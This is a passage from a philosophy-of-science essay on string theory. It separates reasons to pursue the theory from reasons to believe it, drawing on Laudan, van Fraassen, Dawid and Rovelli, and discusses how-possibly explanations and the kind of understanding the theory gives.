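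The everyday work of string theorists is better described as what the philosopher Larry Laudan called pursuit, which means working on a theory because it looks promising. Cabrera thinks that much of the quarrel over string theory comes from confusing reasons to pursue it with reasons to believe it. For instance, when Dawid writes that physicists have "a high degree of trust" in the theory, he could mean that they believe it or that they think it deserves their time.

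| | Pursuit | Full acceptance | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is required? | The theory is promising | Commitment, and belief that the theory is empirically adequate | Belief that the theory is true |
| Is it reasonable for two theories that contradict each other? | Yes | Only if they agree about everything observable | No |
| Can the theory be little more than an idea? | Yes | No | No |

People can also decide to pursue a theory, though most cannot decide to believe one. Cabrera links pursuit with acceptance, but pursuit requires less than acceptance in van Fraassen's sense. A constructive empiricist needs both notions to avoid describing most string theorists as accepting their theory only to a low degree.

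Explanatory merit is a good reason to pursue a theory even if it is not evidence that the theory is true. A theory with a 2% chance of solving a great problem may deserve years of work, especially if its rivals have a smaller chance. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, worries that people slide from judging a theory worth pursuing to treating it as established, and thinks string theory illustrates the danger. Dawid reports that string theorists have become more cautious since the 1990s and now usually defend their work as worth pursuing, but he thinks the arguments for the theory's prospects are as good as they were then.

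The standards for pursuing a theory differ from those for believing it. Physics World's *String theory under scrutiny* grants that string theory has shown signs of progress in unifying and explaining things, but argues that this isn't enough if a programme stagnates in other ways. It contrasts string theory with James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, which led to radio. The physicist Lee Smolin adds that career pressure and groupthink have drawn people away from rival theories. A small chance of success justifies some people working on string theory, but it can't justify nearly everyone doing so, because the rivals have small chances too.

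### How something could be so

In 1957 the philosopher William Dray pointed out that some explanations show only how a thing *could* have happened. Suppose a man's locked office is empty, although nobody saw him come out. A colleague says he might have left by the fire escape. She doesn't know that he did, but she has removed the puzzle of how the room could be empty. Braverman and colleagues found in their survey that many people count such accounts as explanations.

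String theory can give this kind of understanding. Someone who thought that no quantum theory could include gravity would learn from it how the infinities might disappear. Weinberg's argument likewise shows how the cosmological constant could be tiny although no law makes it so. Nobody has to believe in strings or other universes to gain this understanding, but the reasoning has to be right. If string theory turned out to be mathematically inconsistent, it would no longer show how gravity and quantum theory could fit together, just as the fire escape would explain nothing if the office had no window. So even this modest kind of understanding requires some truth, namely that what the theory describes is possible.

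Van Fraassen would be wary of the word "possible". He does not think nature contains possibilities as well as actual events, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he can read "this is possible" as "this occurs in some model of the theory". This reading suits string theory, because physicists can study its models without deciding whether any of them matches the world. Several of the physicists Wolchover interviewed, including some who worked on the recent uniqueness results, described themselves as agnostic about whether string theory is true of our universe. They prefer to work out which ideas follow from which.

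These physicists understand a good deal about string theory and about what a quantum theory of gravity might have to be like. They do not yet understand why gravity behaves as it does, even on Dellsén's undemanding view of understanding, because nobody knows whether the explanations they can now give are correct.
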